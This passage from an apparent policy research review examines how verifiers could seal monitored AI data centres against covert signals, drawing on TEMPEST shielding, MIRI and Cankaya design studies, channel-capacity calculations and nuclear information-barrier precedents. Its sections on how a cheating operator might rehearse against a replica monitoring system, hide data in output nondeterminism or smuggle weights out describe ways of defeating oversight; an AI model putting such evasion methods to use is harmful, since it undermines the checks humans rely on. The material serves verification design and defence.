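The specification's upper frequency may also need to rise. The leak that Xiao and colleagues used overlaps with Wi-Fi frequencies, well below 10 gigahertz. But data links between modern accelerators can carry signals at higher frequencies, and a rack could meet the 100-decibel requirement without being tested at those frequencies.

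New Zealand's rules could be a more selective model for AI data centres. GCSB's *Emanation Security Threat Assessments*, part of the government's information security manual, advises agencies to assess the threat from emanations as early as possible in a project, but does not require TEMPEST testing for every piece of equipment in a secure facility. A similar assessment could help an AI company answer the SL5 draft's questions about zones and racks, because it would start with how close an eavesdropper could get and what the company most needs to hide.

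### Shielding against outside observation

These drafts protect the owner's secrets, and the SL5 draft makes no provision for an outside verifier. Guo and Tomlinson come closest to providing for one. Under their proposal for "verification-by-design", operators would build in continuous monitoring so that users and exporters could trust that a data centre complied with its rules. The proposal does not cover a rival government that distrusts the operator's equipment.

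Following the SL5 draft would remove some of the evidence that a government might otherwise collect, because little radio leakage would get past two layers of shielding. Electricity use is harder to hide because shielding does not reduce it. A meter at the grid connection would still show the site's total consumption, which is enough to calculate an upper limit on its computing or to confirm that the chips are off.

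Thiergart and colleagues give no frequency range for their power conditioning, so it might smooth out the rhythm of training, which repeats about once a second, and the meter might not detect it. Filters that worked only from 1 kilohertz upwards, the range in the enclosure specification, would let the rhythm through.

A verifier also could not treat shielding as a sign of cheating, because a company protecting its weights and a company hiding a forbidden training run would both have reason to buy the same shielded racks. An agreement could ban shielding, but this would leave owners more exposed to eavesdropping by every other state, and many would probably refuse to join.

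The parties could avoid most of this conflict by agreeing to put sensors inside the shield, where signals are at full strength and the shield blocks outside eavesdropping and radio noise. Network traffic could also provide evidence without any stray signal having to pass through the shield. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* suggests that traffic intercepted inside a data centre, or between its hardware and its users, could prove that the operator runs only approved models and no unreported training.

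The SL5 draft would make such sensors awkward to install but not rule them out. Inspectors would need a constant escort from the company's most thoroughly vetted staff. The sensors would have to be wired, and data leaving a Weight Enclave would have to stay under a limit that the owner sets low enough that nobody could send out the weights in any reasonable time.

If a verifier attached a sensor to each of 10,000 chips and received one 16-bit reading from each every second, the readings would total about 630 gigabytes a year. RAND estimated in 2024 that the weights of leading models took up terabytes, so a hidden function in the sensors could in principle send out a substantial part of a model within a year. The owner would have good reason to insist that a computer inside the enclosure process the readings and release only a short result. Thiergart and colleagues already recommend processing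 a model's outputs inside the enclave to save bandwidth.

Some of RAND's other SL5 measures would interfere even with sensors inside the shield. Injected noise can change the signal at the chip, so the verifier's sensor would record the noise too. RAND also proposes that a model take the same time to answer every request. If the chips did extra work to fill that time, a verifier comparing power use with declared work might suspect a hidden workload. The owner could declare the extra work, but the verifier would then have to check that it was only padding. An owner who expects inspections would therefore do better to rely on shielding where possible, because it weakens the signal outside without distorting it for a sensor inside.

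## Design studies for sealing a monitored AI cluster

Network taps can expose a hidden job only if its instructions and results must pass through them. Information could in principle bypass the taps through the air, the power supply, the cooling system or the structure of the building, or someone could carry it out of the cluster by hand.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a tap for every link between a data centre and the outside world. A prover could still run undeclared work, but the tap is meant to make that work useless by ensuring that the results cannot get out unnoticed. This holds only if the tapped links are the only way out, and the design does not close the other routes. Cankaya and colleagues compare the remaining problem to an insider threat, because the verifier has to keep the prover from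 communicating secretly with its own hardware.

Under TEMPEST, governments could rely on the operators of cipher machines to maintain their filters, but under an agreement on AI the operator is the suspected sender. Its staff buy the hardware, hold the keys and repair the racks. A control zone around the building does not help, because the operator owns the zone and can put a receiver in it. The signal is also harder to suppress, because a deliberate sender can choose one that suits the receiver, whereas accidental emissions are faint and hard to receive.

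In May 2026 MIRI published a study of whether a verifier could seal a cluster against such a sender. The study concluded that this is probably achievable in a guarded facility if the agreement allows a leak of a few kilobits per second.

### A prover who loses if caught once

In ordinary computer security, an attacker needs to succeed only once, so the defender has to stop every attack. MIRI argues that an agreement reverses this advantage. The prover has accepted monitoring and wants to look compliant, so it will exploit a gap only if inspectors are unlikely to notice. Cryptographers call such a party a covert adversary. According to Cankaya, deterring one requires the probability of detection, multiplied by the loss from getting caught, to exceed the expected gain from cheating.

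Imperfect defences can meet that condition. If each use of a hidden channel carries an independent 10% risk of detection, the chance that 30 uses all go undetected is 0.9<sup>30</sup>, or about 4%.

The risks may not be independent, however. Cankaya acknowledges that a state could build a secret replica of the monitoring system, practise on it, and then use only a method that had beaten every layer. If a method gets past a sensor for a reason that does not change, it will probably do so again. Unannounced inspections are harder to rehearse for. MIRI also suggests telling the prover the sensors' minimum sensitivity but not their actual sensitivity, so that the prover can never be sure a signal is too faint to detect. This would be difficult to combine with Cankaya's proposal that both sides check whether the sensors behave as specified, because a prover allowed to test the sensors for hidden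 functions could also measure their sensitivity.

Detection is also less of a deterrent if nobody can tell what caused an alarm. A failed check might result from cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. A prover that can plausibly blame a malfunction has little to fear from detection, but if the verifier treats every malfunction as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse. Cankaya proposes testing the system beforehand to learn what its false alarms look like, and agreeing on steps for investigating an anomaly, but does not specify those steps.

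The approach assumes that the prover still cares about getting caught. This might not be true of a state that was about to leave the agreement or that expected a decisive advantage within weeks.

### How small a leak is small enough

The Shannon–Hartley theorem, a basic result of information theory, gives the highest rate at which anyone can send information through a noisy channel:

capacity = bandwidth × log<sub>2</sub>(1 + signal-to-noise ratio)

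Capacity is in bits per second, bandwidth is the width of the frequency range in use, in hertz, and the signal-to-noise ratio is a plain number, not in decibels. At a ratio of 1, or 0 decibels, the logarithm is 1, so a bandwidth of 1 gigahertz has a capacity of 1 gigabit per second. A limit on deliberate senders therefore has to be far stricter than the ratio of 1 that Kuhn accepted for a screen's accidental emissions.

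MIRI calculates how weak a signal must be to limit that gigahertz of bandwidth to 1 kilobit per second. The capacity must be at most a millionth of the bandwidth, so the logarithm in the capacity formula must be at most 0.000001. This limits the signal-to-noise ratio to 2<sup>0.000001</sup> − 1, which is about 0.0000007, or −62 decibels, so the signal must be at least about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise.

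At ratios this low, capacity is almost proportional to the ratio, so each tenfold cut in the permitted rate requires another 10 decibels of suppression. A limit of 5 kilobits per second needs about −55 decibels. No amount of suppression brings the capacity to exactly zero, so no enclosure could satisfy an agreement that required complete silence.

MIRI justifies the tolerance by how little a cheater could do with it. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at one byte each, contains 560 billion bits. Sending it at 5 kilobits per second would take about three and a half years. The rate is also far too low for training one model across several sealed groups of chips, because the groups would have to exchange results continually.

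Smaller secrets would get through easily. Llama 3.2 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so each token takes 17 bits, and 5 kilobits per second could carry nearly 300 tokens a second, which is plenty for a hidden model's written answers. MIRI considers such rates "borderline useless" for inference spread across several groups, particularly if the verifier wipes the chips' memory from time to time. But MIRI also notes that one modern rack has enough memory for more than two copies of the largest leading models, so hidden inference need not be spread out. Cankaya and colleagues regard hidden inference as the main remaining risk at low rates, because the computation stays inside and only the results come out. A limit of a few kilobits per second therefore protects much better against smuggled models and secret training than against a small number of people secretly using a model.

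The limit also has to cover the site as a whole. MIRI's example design seals 72-GPU NVIDIA racks in groups of eight, so a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have about 174 groups. If each group leaked 5 kilobits per second to the outside, the total would be about 870 kilobits per second, enough to send the 70-billion-weight model in just over a week.

### Enclosures, filters, noise, sensors and inspections

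The verifier must first decide what to seal. Sealing each rack separately leaves the fewest chips able to work together unobserved, but it costs more than sealing a group. For inference, MIRI judges that a group of racks is the largest unit anyone needs, since the traffic in and out is mostly text and cheap to monitor.

The example design then combines five kinds of protection:

| Layer | Effect on a hidden channel | Main difficulty |
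|---|---|---|
| Metal enclosures, with gaps between solid parts | Weaken the signal | Openings for air, water, power and fibre |
| Filters on power cables | Weaken the signal | Must let the supply current through |
| Masking noise | Raises the background | Could also hide the signal from the verifier |
| Listening sensors | Force the sender to stay faint | False alarms |
| Inspections | Remove hidden equipment | Downtime and destroyed hardware |

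The layers' effects can be added when expressed in decibels. If masking noise is 22 decibels stronger than any signal the prover could produce without alerting the sensors, an enclosure that weakens the signal by 40 decibels brings the signal-to-noise ratio to −62 decibels. If the enclosure weakens the signal less than expected, the verifier can compensate by adding noise.

An enclosure alone could provide much of the protection. MIRI reports that some enclosures built to the NSA 94-106 specification have achieved about 100 decibels of attenuation in tests between 100 megahertz and 10 gigahertz. This figure isn't directly comparable to the −62 decibels in the calculation, because attenuation is how much the wall weakens a signal, while −62 decibels is the signal-to-noise ratio that remains at the receiver. Without masking noise, a 100-decibel wall achieves that ratio only if the signal would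 be no more than 38 decibels above the noise with the wall removed, and a deliberate sender might well exceed that limit.

Working racks also need large openings in their enclosure for airflow, thick power cables and many optical fibres, and each opening needs complex treatment if the enclosure is to keep its rating. MIRI therefore proposes a cheaper sheet-metal enclosure around each group of racks. Air, water and cables would enter through bent passages, and masking noise would make up for the weaker shielding. The walls would not have to block as much as those in the SL5 draft, and the design may avoid some of the heat problem that contributed to the failure of Bell's enclosed mixer.

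Power filters cannot block everything, because they must pass the current that runs the machines. According to MIRI, commercial filters that manufacturers have tested against the NSA's classified specifications typically let some low frequencies through. The example design adds noise to the cables to mask signals in that range.

Officials objected to Bell's masking proposal because of radio interference. An enclosure around the AI cluster would keep most of the noise in, although MIRI does not examine whether the masking would be legal. Noise would normally hinder the verifier's sensors as much as the prover's receiver, but the verifier generates this noise and knows its exact form. Its sensors can therefore subtract the noise, or listen during brief pauses that the prover cannot predict. In experiments with ordinary radios, cancelling known noise has reduced it by 39 decibels.

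The calculation depends on one number that does not come from physics: the strongest signal a prover could produce without anyone noticing. That number depends on what equipment the prover has hidden, so the bound is only as reliable as the inspections. Inspectors could look over most of a site quickly. Opening a server takes it out of service, and X-rays can then reveal parts that differ from a known good example. The most thorough method is to remove a rack and destroy it in the search.

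Sampling works less well for racks than for data records because each sample is expensive. If a tenth of all racks contained hidden equipment, tearing down ten at random would have a 65% chance of finding some, assuming inspectors never miss it. If only one in a hundred did, the chance would be about 10%, and reaching 95% would take nearly 300 racks. At MIRI's assumed price of $4 million a rack, ten racks cost $40 million and 300 cost $1.2 billion. Inspectors could save money by destroying only the components where equipment would be easiest to hide. MIRI is unsure whether a capable laboratory would find everything that a state could hide in its supply chain.

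### What the cost estimate covers

MIRI estimates that the materials would cost about $35,000 to $150,000 for each group of eight racks, or roughly 0.1% to 0.5% of the price of the racks. For a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, the total would be $6 million to $26 million. Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept a verification system if it adds less than 10% to the cost of the hardware, and ideally less than 1%. MIRI's estimate for materials is below both limits.

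The estimate leaves out the cost of staff and inspections. A site would need guards and inspectors around the clock, probably from several countries so that they could watch one another. A single inspection that tore down ten racks would cost more than the materials for the entire cluster.

Power filters are the largest uncertainty in the cost of materials. Manufacturers mostly build them by hand to order, so no price exists for the quantities an agreement would require. MIRI calculated the lower figure by doubling the cost of the main components to cover assembly and testing.

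Training could push the cost above the stated range. The verifier could convert each optical signal to an electrical one at the enclosure's boundary and send it on with a new light source, so that the prover can't hide a second signal in the outgoing light. Inference needs only a handful of these converters for each group, but large-scale training needs hundreds, and MIRI puts their cost at a single-digit percentage of the price of the servers. The verifier could instead check a random selection of the links, which is cheaper but leaves the others unobserved at any given moment.

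All of this comes from three weeks of research, and nobody has built a prototype. MIRI expects that states would want to build one and have specialists try to defeat it before relying on the design. The study claims to cover every physical route that could carry a useful amount of information, but it concedes that this is a strong claim and invites others to challenge it. The NSA's experience is a reason for caution, since its engineers in the 1950s kept discovering new leaks before they had fixed the old ones. One overlooked route would defeat the system, however well the verifier had sealed the rest. The low price is therefore good evidence that the known remedies are affordable, but little evidence that they are sufficient.

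### Keeping the verifier's devices from leaking

The prover, by contrast, worries that the verifier's devices might contain hidden transmitters. The taps are a particular concern because they handle unencrypted traffic.

A tolerance of a few kilobits per second gives the prover little protection. At 5 kilobits per second, a hidden transmitter could send about 20 gigabytes in a year. That is less than a third of the 70-billion-weight model, but more than enough for the code that trained it. A 256-bit cipher key would take about a twentieth of a second. Like the operator of a cipher machine, a prover guarding its own secrets may be compromised by a single leak. The verifier may fear exposure too, which would restrain it somewhat. An enclosure that blocks the prover's hidden signals also blocks the verifier's.

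The verifier must still receive something, and that connection needs its own safeguards. In the design by Cankaya and colleagues, the tap sends the verifier only digital fingerprints of the traffic, over a dedicated optical fibre. The checks on this fibre work as follows:

1. A passive splitter gives the prover an exact copy of everything the tap sends.
2. The prover calculates the same fingerprints from its own record of the traffic and confirms that they match.
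3. A device under the prover's control receives the fingerprints and sends them on at times of its own choosing, with a new light source. This removes anything the tap might have hidden in the timing or in the light itself.
4. A second splitter lets the verifier confirm that the prover's device has not altered the fingerprints.

Both sides have to trust the splitters, but not each other's processors. The simplest splitter is two glass fibres fused together, and an inspector can examine it under a microscope.

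Other links follow the same principle. The verifier sends its requests for data over a one-way connection, with only a laser at the sending end and only a detector at the receiving end. In Cankaya's design, the sensors that monitor for hidden signals would send the verifier only an alarm. When the verifier wants to examine some of the underlying data, each side's computer analyses it inside the data centre, and no result leaves unless the two computers agree.

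A little information can still escape. A device could be rigged to fail as a signal, and the failure would reveal one bit to the verifier. Cankaya suggests agreeing in advance on how many faults to accept before investigating.

AI models do not always give exactly the same answer to the same question, so a verifier who re-runs a calculation has to accept small differences, and a prover could hide information in them. For a cluster of 200,000 GPUs serving users at full capacity, the worst-case estimate by Cankaya and colleagues is about 8,000 times the 5 kilobits per second in MIRI's example. This information would leave through the tap in traffic that looked legitimate, so sealing the walls down to a few kilobits per second would achieve little until developers can make the calculations exactly repeatable. Cankaya and colleagues think this is feasible and cite software that already does it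 under fixed conditions.

### How nuclear inspectors see only an agreed result

Arms-control researchers have worked on a similar conflict since the 1980s. An inspector wants proof that an object awaiting dismantlement is a real nuclear warhead. Measuring its radiation can provide that proof but would also reveal how the weapon works. According to *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (2018), concern about this leakage has prevented the practical use of warhead authentication for more than fifty years.

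The proposed solution is an information barrier, a combination of equipment and procedures that measures the object in full but shows the inspector only an agreed result. The Russian nuclear laboratory at Sarov built one called the AVNG, with American support, and demonstrated it in June 2009. *The Design and Implementation of the AVNG Measurement System*, by Razinkov, Kondratov and colleagues, describes three pairs of red and green lamps that show whether a container holds plutonium, whether it holds more than 2 kilograms, and whether the mixture of isotopes is typical of weapons. Optical fibres connect the operator's panel to a shielded box that contains the rest of the system.

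The idea included emission control from early on. *Information Barrier Functional Requirements* (MacArthur and Whiteson, 1998) contains a list prepared for a workshop of American, Russian and International Atomic Energy Agency experts. Under "Hardware Emissions Control", it lists emission through the air and transmission through conductors such as power wiring. Bell had to block the same two routes with shielding and filters.

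*Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration Attribute Measurement System with Information Barrier* (Whiteson and MacArthur, 1999) is the fuller version. It requires the barrier to minimise transmission inwards as well as outwards, because a signal from outside could manipulate the measurement. It lists three ways for secrets to escape: through the connection that carries the agreed result, through other connections and activities such as power cables and maintenance, and as radiated sound, light or radio waves. Its main advice is to have as few openings in the barrier as possible. It ranks removing a leak altogether as the best remedy, and puts rules about what people may do last, because people make mistakes over long periods.

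Neither document contains a numerical emission limit or mentions TEMPEST, so negotiators on AI could borrow the structure of the requirements but not a threshold. Some of the rules would also be hard to follow in a data centre. Whiteson and MacArthur allow maintenance of the inspection equipment only when both parties are represented. This is practical for a measuring system that operates occasionally, but if the same rule applied to everything inside a sealed AI cluster, where hardware fails daily, inspectors would have to attend constant repairs.

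A barrier that displays only "valid" or "invalid" can still reveal secret information. Reinhardt, Hamel and colleagues modelled such a barrier in *Information Theoretic Metric of Verification System Performance*. In their example, the owner wanted to hide which of two isotopes an object contained, which is one bit of information. With a badly chosen acceptance range, the display could reveal nearly 0.8 of that bit, because the radiation count that determined the answer also depended on the isotope. A narrower range revealed very little about the isotope and still gave useful evidence that the object was genuine.

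A verifier of AI would ask for far more answers, because Cankaya expects automated systems to screen millions of workloads a day. A million yes-or-no answers could carry at most a million bits if "yes" and "no" were equally likely, and at most about 11,000 bits if 999 in every 1,000 were "yes". A prover whose declarations nearly always pass would therefore reveal little through the answers themselves, though frequent failures would leak more and raise suspicion.

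### Why neither side trusted the electronics

An information barrier has to satisfy two parties who suspect each other. *Certification* assures the host, who owns the warhead, that the equipment does not leak secrets. *Authentication* assures the inspector that the equipment reports what it measures. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, concluded that nobody had built a barrier that met both demands in almost thirty years of research, and attributed this to a lack of trust in the electronics.

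Certification and authentication interfere with each other. To certify a device, the host may need to examine it closely, perhaps alone, which gives the host an ideal opportunity to tamper with it. To authenticate it afterwards, the inspector may want to take it apart while it could still hold secret measurements. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, shows how much access a host could expect. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports that inspectors had to send their equipment 30 days ahead, that the host could partly dismantle it during an eight-hour examination, and that the equipment stayed in a building under the host's control between uses.

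The arrangement was workable because the equipment only counted neutrons, mainly to confirm that an object was not nuclear, and never measured a warhead. No more ambitious system had been tested under the treaty when it expired in February 2026.

Vavrek and colleagues propose a way for inspectors to check equipment for tampering after a host returns it. Before handing over a detector, the inspectors run it through a secret sequence of random settings and record the output. When they get it back, they repeat the sequence and look for differences larger than chance would explain. The method detected both kinds of tampering that the researchers tried on a laboratory detector, but it would fail if the host could restore the original software before returning the equipment. Vavrek and colleagues still describe authentication as an open problem.

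Inspecting the chips directly is no easier. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) calls it "exceedingly difficult" to certify that an electronic barrier has no hidden functions, and says satisfactory proof may never be possible. A modern chip has far too many parts to check, and they are too small for X-rays to resolve. Cankaya mentions an experiment in which researchers sabotaged a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon. The layout stayed intact, and the change was nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope.

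Some researchers have responded by making the equipment simpler. Kütt and Glaser built a barrier based on an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its processor has about 4,200 transistors, which enthusiasts have mapped completely, and it is implausible that anyone in the 1970s planted a flaw in it to defeat warhead inspections. The prototype could detect small differences between radioactive sources in two or three minutes, but it also needed two new circuit cards, whose age gives no such assurance against planted flaws.

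*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes an information barrier with no digital processors or software. Its circuit has about 500 ordinary components, each around a centimetre across, and inspectors can X-ray or test every one. The circuit counts neutrons that arrive within agreed intervals and blocks the rest. The full detector signal, which could reveal secrets, reaches only 15 of the components. In the laboratory, the researchers used the circuit to tell highly enriched uranium from depleted uranium. They acknowledge that someone could still substitute a component during manufacture or shipping, and that they have not dealt with the detector, its power supply or the cables.

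No circuit of 500 parts could re-run a language model, so Cankaya advises against trying to build an AI chip that rival states could both trust. Cankaya instead proposes that fast but untrusted accelerators re-run the model, while a small, simple computer on each side compares the results and controls what goes out. Only the splitters, one-way links and enclosures need to satisfy both parties.

A simpler measurement might suit the nuclear approach better. A meter could light a lamp when a hall of chips has used more than an agreed amount of energy. It would need only a sensor, a running total and a comparison. Engineers could probably build it from parts that both sides can inspect, and the verifier would learn nothing about the models from it. The verifier would still have to make sure that all the hall's power went through the meter.
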